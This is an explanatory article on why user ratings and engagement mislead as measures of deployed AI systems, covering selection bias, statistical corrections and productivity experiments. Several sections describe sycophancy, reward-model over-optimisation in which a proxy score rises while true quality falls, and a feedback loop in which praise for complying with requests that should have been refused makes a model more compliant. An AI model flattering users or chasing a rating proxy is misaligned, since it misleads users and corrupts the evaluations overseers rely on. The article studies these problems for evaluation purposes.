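# User feedback as a measure of deployed AI systems: why ratings and engagement mislead, and how feedback loops distort evaluation

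## What user feedback measures, and three ways it can go wrong

User feedback is the evidence people leave behind when they use an AI system, which its makers use to judge how well it works. It includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, star ratings, votes between two answers, written complaints, further messages and return visits. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants, search engines and recommendation systems collect it to fix their products, choose between versions, train new models and decide what to release.

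Developers rely on user feedback because a product in use has no answer key. Before release, they can test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count the correct ones. When someone asks a chatbot to redraft a letter to a landlord, nobody at the company knows what the best letter would have been, or whether the landlord agreed to the request. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), writing from inside the technology company Cisco, report in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that a deployed language model handles millions of unlabelled interactions, and only a small fraction of users comment on them. Feedback then serves as a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of one that matters but that they cannot measure directly or in time.

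### The signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a vote or a written complaint. It usually arrives within moments of the answer and is attached to that answer, so an engineer can open the conversation and look. But users rarely give it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks as they used the company's internal coding assistant. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a response rate (the share of interactions that receive explicit feedback) of 0.6%. A single rating is also hard to interpret. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting product feedback and recalls how users explained a thumbs-down when researchers asked. Some had disliked the look of the response,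 some had read the scale backwards, and some were angry at a different product.

People also show their opinion of a response in their next message. "Could you label the y-axis?" is both a new request and a mild complaint. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted such messages into praise, rephrasings of the earlier request, corrections, bare statements that the answer was wrong, and requests for clarification. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The Google developers' messages were also more often negative than positive. Software that classified their tone marked about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. This covered over ten times as many turns as the thumbs ratings, but less accurately, since the software agreed with human readers three times in four.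 Much dissatisfaction probably goes unwritten. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) compared their models' predictions with users' own reports of dissatisfaction. Using the messages alone, the models scored at most 15 points above the 17.8% expected from blind guessing.

Engagement signals are behaviours that a company treats as signs of satisfaction, such as a click, a further message or a return visit. Users produce them without stopping to judge anything, so the signals cover nearly everyone, and they build up over seconds or months. However, it can be hard to tell whether more engagement is good or bad. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, positive ones about six and neutral ones about four, so a team that treated long conversations as successes would have counted a fair amount of frustration as success. OpenAI's *What we’re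 optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company watches return visits instead. A return visit suggests that the product was worth coming back to, but it doesn't show which answer was good, or why.

Later outcomes come closest to what developers want to know, such as whether a program still ran a month later or whether advice about a lab result matched what the doctor found. These outcomes result from events or other people's actions days or years after the conversation. The company often never learns of them, and when it does, it can seldom trace them to one answer.

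### Five uses

*Finding faults* is the least demanding use of feedback. One complaint is enough if it points to a real error, even if the person who complained is unlike the typical user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked two models to revise the answers with and without a model-written comment on the fault. The larger model repaired 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it, and the smaller one repaired 77.9% and 42.7%. Comments from real users also helped, raising the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller, though the automatic grading in this test agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers also took the real cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed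 the problem, and asked a strong AI judge to pick the better answer. It chose the repaired one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Some faults that are obvious to the person who asked the question therefore seem to be nearly invisible to an automated grader.

An A/B test compares two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the version itself. The test therefore shows which version caused a change in the metric, but not whether the metric is the right one. If version B flatters people and they press thumbs-up more often, the test will correctly show that B causes more thumbs-up, even if B's answers are no better.

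Comparing two versions cancels errors that affect both equally. If ratings run ten points too low under both, the difference between them is still correct. This no longer holds when the new version changes who rates, for example by being so pleasant that contented users start rating. Tests can also be too short to measure the outcomes companies care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. A typical test at these platforms lasts between three days and three months, while business goals play out over quarters or years. Companies bridge the gap with a surrogate, an early measurement they use to predict a change's effect on a later outcome. The participants thought effects rarely change sign in the long run, but they named changes to content quality among the exceptions, and a change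 in how a chatbot answers looks a lot like a change to content quality.

*Estimating how good a system is overall* is harder than comparing two versions, because bias in who gives feedback can cancel out when it affects both versions equally. If a manager wants to know whether an assistant satisfies 60% or 90% of its users, the accuracy of the estimate depends on who answered.

*Training* puts the most strain on a signal. Developers often use ratings or preferences to build a reward model, a model that learns to predict how people would rate an answer and whose score then guides the training of another model. The reward model is a proxy, and over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stood for stalls or falls. The standard measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too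 expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the true judge, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised against the small ones. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. There the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score climbs at first, peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. The small reward model's own score went on rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no reason to stop.

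More data raises the limit, but slowly. In a similar set-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows. If K is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 40%. An inaccurate proxy does not always lead to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of selection does harm. Only errors that favour particular kinds of answer can do harm.

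*Deciding on release* requires evidence about harms that users may not notice or may even enjoy, which their average ratings can easily hide. It also requires evidence that was not used to train the model, because a signal that helped shape a model is a weak independent check on it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in small A/B tests before a launch, and for one update in April 2025 it had also added thumbs data to the training reward.

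### Three sources of error

**The wrong sample.** A hotel that judges itself by its comment cards hears from guests who found a cockroach and guests who got a free upgrade, and very little from those who slept well and left. This is selection bias, error that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from those not observed. If every thumb is accurate, the average rating of an AI system estimates

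P(good | rated),

the probability that an answer is good given that somebody rated it. The makers want P(good), the probability that any answer is good. By Bayes' rule the two are related as

P(good | rated) = P(good) × P(rated | good) / P(rated),

so they agree only when users rate good answers as readily as they rate answers in general. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that they do not, since people respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. Statisticians call such data missing not at random: whether a rating exists depends on the very quality it is meant to reveal. A larger pile of ratings does not help, because it only pins down P(good | rated) more precisely.

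**Feedback can measure the wrong thing or come at the wrong time.** A driver thanks a stranger for clear directions and finds out twenty minutes later that they lead to the wrong town. A rating given at the kerb would have been sincere but worthless. Having every user rate every answer would not fix this, because a rating records how the answer seemed before the outcome was known. Nam and colleagues note this problem with their own method, since a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand and pleased by one with a subtle mistake.

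Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is the most studied example. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Recent evidence supports this only in part, because the preference varies a good deal with who is choosing and what researchers ask of them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. For moral claims that did not hold up, it was 23.4 points among users voting on a public website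 and slightly negative among annotators recruited in five countries for research on differences in values.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training and found that most of it was present before the models had learned from any preferences. After the earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons. The study used small models and open datasets, not a deployed product. Its results are strong evidence against preferences as the main origin of sycophancy in such models, but they leave open how much more sycophantic a model could become if a company trained it to earn thumbs-up ratings.

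**The feedback loop.** In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that its makers later use to train or judge it. For example, a bookseller who displays last month's bestsellers by the door and sees them sell best again might conclude that customers have steady tastes, when the display may have helped sell the books. Chatbot makers could create such a loop without noticing. Liu and colleagues read the prompts behind users' praise and found that some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A company that trained on this praise would get a more compliant model, which might well draw more such requests and praise, and the ratings would rise with each round.

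Over-optimisation can happen without a feedback loop. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the comparisons stayed fixed while the model moved away from them, and a judge that the optimisation did not affect measured the decline. In a loop, the data change along with the model, so fresh ratings may confirm the drift instead of exposing it. Escaping the loop requires some data that the system did not influence, such as the bookseller's counts after a month of filling the table at random.

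## Estimating an assistant's quality from the few users who rate it

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month and 8,300 of them are good. Users rate 0.5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, and every rating is honest. The company can then expect 41.5 thumbs-up and 85 thumbs-down, so only 33% of the ratings are positive even though 83% of the answers are good.

The following month, engineers raise the quality to 88%. In the same release, designers make the feedback button easier to find, and the response rate on bad answers rises from 5% to 8%. The 8,800 good answers now receive 44 thumbs-up, the 1,200 bad ones receive 96 thumbs-down, and the score falls to 31%. A manager who watched only the score might well withdraw an update that had removed more than a quarter of the bad answers. An A/B test that gave one group both the new model and the new button would show the same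 two-point drop.

### Weighting the ratings

If the company knew the response rates, it could correct the score. At a response rate of 0.5%, each thumbs-up stands for 200 good answers, and at 5% each thumbs-down stands for 20 bad ones. Multiplying gives 41.5 × 200 = 8,300 good answers and 85 × 20 = 1,700 bad ones, so the corrected score is the true 83%. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, and call the chance that a case enters the data its propensity.

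The difficulty is that the company sees only the counts. Write q for the share of good answers, r₁ for the response rate on good answers and r₀ for the response rate on bad ones. The counts supply two equations:

thumbs-up per answer = q × r₁

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × r₀

There are three unknowns, so the company can pick almost any quality and find response rates to match. Every row of this table produces exactly 41.5 thumbs-up and 85 thumbs-down.

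| Quality | Response rate, good answers | Response rate, bad answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.27% | 1.27% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.83% | 1.70% | 2 |
| 70% | 0.59% | 2.83% | 5 |
| 83% | 0.50% | 5.00% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.46% | 8.50% | 18 |

This is an identification problem: the data fit several answers equally well, and even a year of thumbs would not favour any row. Dividing one equation by the other shows what is missing:

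q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (r₀ / r₁)

The company needs only the ratio of the two response rates. The formula gives 33% for a ratio of 1 and 83% for a ratio of 10.

A company can do without the ratio if the chance of a rating depends only on something it records for every answer, such as the topic. Statisticians confusingly call the absent ratings "missing at random", even though the chance of a rating may vary a great deal from topic to topic. Suppose 8,000 of the answers help with writing and 90% of them are good, while 2,000 deal with billing and 55% are good. Overall quality is again 83%. If users rate 0.5% of the writing answers and 5% of the billing answers, whether good or bad, the plain average is 65%, because most of the ratings are for billing answers. Averaging within each topic and then weighting by the topic's share of all answers gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% =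 83%. Pollsters use this method, called post-stratification, when too few young people answer the phone.

Post-stratification fails when annoyed users are more likely to rate than satisfied users within the same topic, because the ratings are then missing not at random. If both topics have the original response rates of 0.5% for good answers and 5% for bad ones, the writing score falls to 47% and the billing score to 11%. Weighting the two scores by topic gives 40%, so post-stratification recovers only 7 of the missing 50 points.

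### Songs people chose to rate and songs they were given

Researchers on music recommendation met this problem long before chatbots and found a way to measure the missing response rates. Yahoo's LaunchCast was an internet radio service that let listeners rate each song from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey in which volunteers were each asked to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. It compares the results with ratings that 5,400 of the volunteers had already given to songs in the same set during ordinary use.

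Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The listeners do not seem to have used the scale differently in the study, because in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both in the study and outside it, and the two scores mostly agreed. From the two sets of ratings, the researchers estimated the chance that a song had a rating, given how much the listener liked it. The chance was 1.4% for one-star songs, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A five-star song was therefore about 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song, the reverse of the pattern in the worked example.

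Part of this bias probably reflects what the station played. Almost 78% of the listeners said they would "very often" rate a song they hated, but a service that responds to ratings would play them few such songs. Chatbot users see an answer before they decide whether to rate it, so this part of the bias would not carry over to chatbot ratings.

Knowing the response rates made the predictions much more accurate. A model that assumed the missing ratings were missing at random had an average error of 1.21 stars on the randomly chosen songs, while a model given the five measured response rates had an average error of 0.71. When the second model had to learn the rates itself, with the measured values as a guide, its error was still lower than the first model's but far above 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every unrated song would have received two stars. The measured rates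 came from only 400 listeners, whose ratings of randomly chosen songs were combined with their ordinary ratings.

The direction of the bias depends on why people rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) note in *Recommender Systems* that LaunchCast listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated, because rating was their only way to influence the playlist. They had no need to rate songs they felt neutral about. On YouTube, by contrast, about 90% of ratings were the maximum.

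*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) extends the separation of opinion from response to language models, using reward models trained on what users do, such as copying an answer. The method assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also moved to act. An answer that nobody copied may be bad, or its readers may have had no reason to paste it anywhere. The copy rate gives only the product of the probabilities of liking and acting, so the developer needs other information to separate them.

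*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of what people used the Bing Copilot chatbot for, kept 100,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings separate from a random sample of about 100,000 because the researchers suspected strong selection bias. They ran most of their analysis on the random sample, using a language model to judge whether Copilot had completed each task. Across types of work, the completion rates still correlated with the share of positive thumbs at above 0.75. The formula above suggests a reason. If the ratio of response rates is similar for every type of work, the odds are all wrong by about the same factor, so biased ratings can still be useful for ranking. But the language model was a rough judge. In a separate check, it agreed only weakly with people, who agreed only weakly with one another.

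### Correcting the score from ratings alone

Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate an assistant's quality without any random ratings, using thumbs ratings and some background knowledge of how people use feedback buttons. They start from a product whose ratings gave a quality of 34% and whose true quality they put at 83%. Both figures come from an earlier description of the method, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Morandi and Viswanathan call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it comes from a correction and not from people checking the answers. They also leave validation on a labelled live product to future work. The 49-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how far ratings mislead in practice.

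The method begins by grouping users' requests into topics according to their meaning. The basic model then has two stages for each topic c:

m_c ~ Binomial(n_c, s_c)

y_c ~ Binomial(m_c, q_c)

Here n_c is the number of answers on topic c, m_c the number with a rating and y_c the number with a positive rating. The model estimates s_c, the chance that an answer gets a rating, and q_c, the quality. This Bayesian model starts from a prior, a range of values that the researchers consider plausible in advance, and updates it with the data. It treats the topics as related, so the estimate for a topic with only four ratings ends up close to the average of the others. The final estimate weights each q_c by the topic's share of all answers. This is post-stratification with an allowance for small samples, and it also assumes that users within a topic are equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

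A fuller version drops that assumption and gives each topic separate response rates for good and bad answers. Each topic then has three unknowns but only two counts, so the estimates depend on the priors. In the version that worked best, the researchers centred the prior for the response rate on good answers at 7%, and the prior for the ratio of the bad-answer rate to the good-answer rate at 2.5. They used no informative prior on quality.

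They tested the models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four AI answers scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4. A score of 7 or more counted as good, which made the true quality 62.5%. They dropped nearly half of a sample of 20,000 answers because the prompts fitted no topic, then simulated users rating the rest. Each topic had a base response rate between 2% and 12%. For bad answers, they multiplied this rate by a random factor up to a set maximum. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

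| Largest ratio of bad to good response | Plain average | Basic two-stage model | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, which doesn't match the results at the two milder settings. At the main setting, where the largest ratio is 10, the four models without informed priors were off by 22 to 33 points. Three of their estimates were too low, and the fourth, 85%, was too high.

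The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times at this setting. The basic model's 95% interval, the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, was typically 6 points wide and never contained it. With informed priors, the interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide. In the main run it ran from 38% to 72%, too wide for a company to detect a 5-point improvement. The simulated users also rated 16.7% of answers, more than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers report for real products.

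### How much the priors contribute

Much of the model's success comes from the 7% base response rate in its prior. The simulator drew base response rates evenly between 2% and 12%, so their average was also 7%, and the researchers say they calibrated the prior for this simulator. Knowing that average makes the full model nearly unnecessary. At the main setting, 16.7% of answers received a rating and 26.2% of the ratings were positive, so 4.4% of all answers received a thumbs-up. Dividing 4.4% by 7% gives a quality of 62%, which is almost exactly right, while the full model's estimate was 55%.

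A mistaken prior can make the estimate worse than a plain average. When simulated users rated good and bad answers equally often, the informed model's prior still pulled it towards a ratio of 2.5, and its error was five times that of the plain average. The company also cannot find the best model by checking which one predicts the feedback best. The basic and informed models predicted held-out feedback about equally well, but one missed the true quality by 26 points and the other by 8.

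An operator probably can't know the right priors. A dashboard shows thumbs-up per answer, which is quality multiplied by the response rate on good answers. Morandi and Viswanathan accept that separating the two requires guessing the quality, and they suggest assuming about 50%. The response rate on good answers is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and the ratio of the response rate on bad answers to that on good answers is thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. But if the operator puts these values back into the equations, the estimated quality is 50%, whatever the dashboard showed. In the worked example, this is the estimate in the second row of the table, 33 points below the true quality.

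The researchers deny that this is circular. They argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error for any true quality from 30% to 70%, a range they consider wider than reasonable for a commercial product. Their opening example, at 83%, lies outside it. Their suggestion that a company set the priors once and keep them fixed is more convincing, since later changes in the ratings could reveal changes in quality. As they say, this works only while the feedback buttons stay the same, so it would fail after the redesign in the worked example.

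### Response rates in real products

Published response rates for chat products are scarce and depend on the unit counted. The 0.6% for Google's coding assistant is a share of turns, while the 2% from Nam and colleagues is the share of conversations with a thumb. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbots are rarer still, at about 0.1%. Rates were higher for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports thumbs on about 4.5% of its messages, given by 31% of users in 19% of conversations.

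Paid workers also judged samples of both rated and unrated BlenderBot messages, so one can calculate that users rated about 3.3% of the good messages and 6.8% of the bad ones. Users were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to rate a bad message as a good one. This is close to the ratio of 2.5 that Morandi and Viswanathan assume, so their figure is reasonable for at least one real chatbot.

Even a perfect correction for response rates would have raised BlenderBot's share of positive thumbs only from about half to about 66%, while the workers judged 83% of its messages good. If every thumb had matched the workers' verdict, about 68% would have been positive, so the difference in response rates explains less than half of the gap. Most of the rest arose because users and workers disagreed. The workers approved of nearly half the messages that users had disliked and rejected about one in ten that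 users had liked.

Some users were testing or provoking the bot, and in about a quarter of conversations a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. But other users may have been right, noticing faults that the workers missed. The corrections described so far all assume that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an honest report of quality, and these data show how much can depend on that assumption.

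*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, but warns that the people who rate are self-selected. Satisfied users may give most of the ratings because they are more likely to rate or because there are more of them. If 75% of ratings are positive, then 75% of all users are satisfied if both groups rate equally often, 86% if dissatisfied users rate twice as often, and 60% if satisfied users do.

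Many people fail to rate answers for reasons that have little to do with the answers themselves. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that some did not know they could give feedback and others lacked the time. Someone who has never noticed the button rates neither good nor bad answers, which reduces the number of ratings without necessarily biasing them. The score will still be inaccurate if these people differ from those who rate, for instance because they are new to the product and ask vaguer questions.

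### Asking a random sample

A company can avoid much of this error by choosing answers at random and asking the people who received them whether they were good. Suppose it samples 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in the worked example. If everyone replies, about 830 should say yes, with a margin of error of a little over 2 percentage points. In practice, many will ignore the question. If 40% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied users reply, the company gets 332 positive replies and 102 negative ones, a score of 76%. That is about 7 points too low, compared with 50 points too low for the unsolicited thumbs ratings.

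Asking a sample of users also limits how wrong the estimate can be. Anywhere from none to all of the 566 people who did not reply might have been satisfied, so the quality of the sampled answers must lie between 33% and 90%. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.4% to 99% for the unsolicited thumbs ratings.

Small groups who have agreed to help may give feedback much more often. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis in which researchers asked participants for feedback after each completed analysis. They received 96 reports for 111 conversations (86.5%), with a range of 67% to 100% across participants. This is only a rough guide to the response rate because an analysis could take several conversations, and members of the public would probably respond less often.

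Even when a company selects answers at random and asks users to rate them, the people who reply are not necessarily a random sample. In the Yahoo study, the songs were chosen at random, but the listeners had volunteered by clicking a link, so the results cannot show how everyone else would have rated the songs. A pop-up question also misses people who have already stopped using the product. The company could avoid non-response by having its own staff judge the sampled answers, but the BlenderBot results suggest that staff and users would often disagree.

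A random sample can also make the ordinary thumbs ratings more useful. If the company learns from a good sample that quality is 83%, it can use the formula to calculate that the ratio of response rates is 10, then correct the ratings in later months with that ratio. The correction works only while people's rating habits stay the same. After the redesign the true ratio is 16, and a company still using 10 would convert the 44 thumbs-up and 96 thumbs-down into a quality of 82%. It would see a small decline from 83% when quality had risen to 88%, so it needs a fresh sample whenever it changes the buttons.

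## Tools for work: felt usefulness against measured performance

A good random sample removes the error that comes from who chooses to rate, but the people who answer may still be mistaken. Two experiments on AI tools for work can reveal such mistakes because the researchers questioned every participant and also measured the work itself. In one, people gave lower ratings to the version of a writing assistant that led to better texts. In the other, programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

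### A writing assistant that asked more of its users

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft Research with 297 workers. Each person wrote two workplace proposals with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working at a client company. For the first text, 153 randomly chosen people used a version with two extra panels. One panel prompted them to state their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do. The other offered ways to break the job into parts. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 people had an ordinary chat window beside the document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second text.

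A language model, GPT-5.4, scored every text from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including the quality of the argument and the feasibility of the proposal. Its first scores were sensitive to headings and layout, which were more prominent in the texts written with the panels, so the researchers stripped out the formatting and scored everything again. After that, the panels raised the average score by 0.09 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16), or 0.29 standard deviations. A random text written with the panels would score higher than a random text written without them about 58% of the time. On the second text, when the panels were gone, the people who had used them still scored 0.07 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations.

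Paid human raters also marked 107 of the texts and found much larger gaps, of 0.44 and 0.43 points. The raters saw the original formatting, which may have swayed them, and their marks agreed only moderately with the model's. The panels probably improved the texts, but it is hard to say by how much.

After the first text, the researchers asked participants to rate the AI tool's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.40 with the panels and 4.77 without them. After adjusting for writing skill and how often people used AI, the researchers found a gap of 0.34 points, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.51. People who had the panels also felt less in control and reported a higher mental load, 4.71 compared with 3.96 on a ten-point scale. The difference in load mostly disappeared once the panels were gone.

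A company that ran this as an A/B test and relied on the helpfulness ratings would have dropped the panels. That might have been reasonable. People with the panels spent 28 minutes on the first text, compared with 16 for the others, and a busy person could fairly decide that the improvement wasn't worth another 12 minutes. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that ease of use can understate the value of support, which seems right for the quality of the text. But participants were rating helpfulness, and a slower tool may be less helpful to someone with other things to do.

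The timing of the question also put the panels at a disadvantage. People gave their ratings before they worked on the second text, on which both groups took just under 11 minutes and those who had used the panels wrote better proposals. Each person had used only one version when asked, so no one could compare the two.

Three days later, the researchers asked people what they had written about. Of those who had used the panels, 64.6% could name a topic for the first text and 54.4% for the second, against 45.6% and 38.0% of the others. An answer counted even if it named the topic of the other text. Only 159 people came back, so the estimates are very imprecise and this is weaker evidence than the quality scores. The two groups returned at nearly the same rate, which makes a biased comparison less likely. The researchers also did not preregister the study, meaning they had not publicly committed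 to their analysis before seeing the data.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an error in the opposite direction in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they did, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

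The programmers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. METR's measure was the change in time per task:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive S means that AI made the work slower. The estimate was +19%, after adjusting for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers had expected to need 76 minutes with it, but they took 119. At the end of the study, they thought AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 minutes from a description of the study.

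The 119 minutes also came from the programmers, who logged their own hours, but Becker and colleagues got similar results with other measures of time. The programmers were reasonable judges of how long a task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hours they later logged. They misjudged the difference AI made, which they could have seen directly only by doing the same task twice, with and without AI, each time as if for the first time.

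Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the assistant and checking its work. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, but others noticed no difference.

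After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. A company that judged its product by return visits would have counted this as a success, and perhaps it was, since people may sensibly prefer easier work even if it takes longer. But the company would have been wrong to conclude that the tool was saving them time.

The METR trial found a slowdown with tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date, and in a setting that was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them well enough to work quickly without help. The result can be very different on a small, new task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers raced to build a simple web server, and Becker and colleagues give the gain from AI there as 56%. The METR trial was also small, and some participants said that being in a study had led them to use AI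 too much. These are good reasons not to expect the same slowdown elsewhere, but weaker reasons to dismiss the programmers' mistaken belief about their speed, because they were judging their own work, in their own projects, after many hours with the tool.

The two experiments also suggest that no standard correction would make self-reports match measured performance. Marking down every favourable self-report would have given a company a more accurate picture of Cursor but a less accurate one of the writing panels.

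### The people and tasks that left the next trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its main result. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The table gives the change in time per task, so negative numbers mean faster work.

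| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The signs are easy to misread. METR (2026) reports the later results as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, where negative numbers mean faster work. In some other accounts, negative numbers mean slower work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, gives the slowdown in the first trial as −19%.

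Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they are compatible with AI making no difference. METR still thinks the programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the true gain was probably larger than the table shows, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that gained the most from AI.

Programmers who took part had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and by late 2025 more were refusing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

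Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the programmer keeps 30 of those 40 out of the trial, the average saving among the remaining 70 tasks is only 11%. Using a coin flip to decide which of the 70 are done with AI gives the right answer for those tasks, but not for all 100. As with thumbs ratings, collecting more data in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

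Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long either task took. METR believes the missing people and tasks were a minority, which would limit the bias, but the missing people include the heaviest users of AI.

The refusals don't prove that AI saves time, even though people turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to work without it. Most of the programmers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. In this case METR had other grounds for expecting a gain, including better tools and the direction of its own estimates.

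### Asking more careful questions

Since then, METR has tried several other ways to measure the benefit. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if they would never have built it by hand, they may have gained very little.

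Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey has the same self-selection problem as unsolicited ratings.

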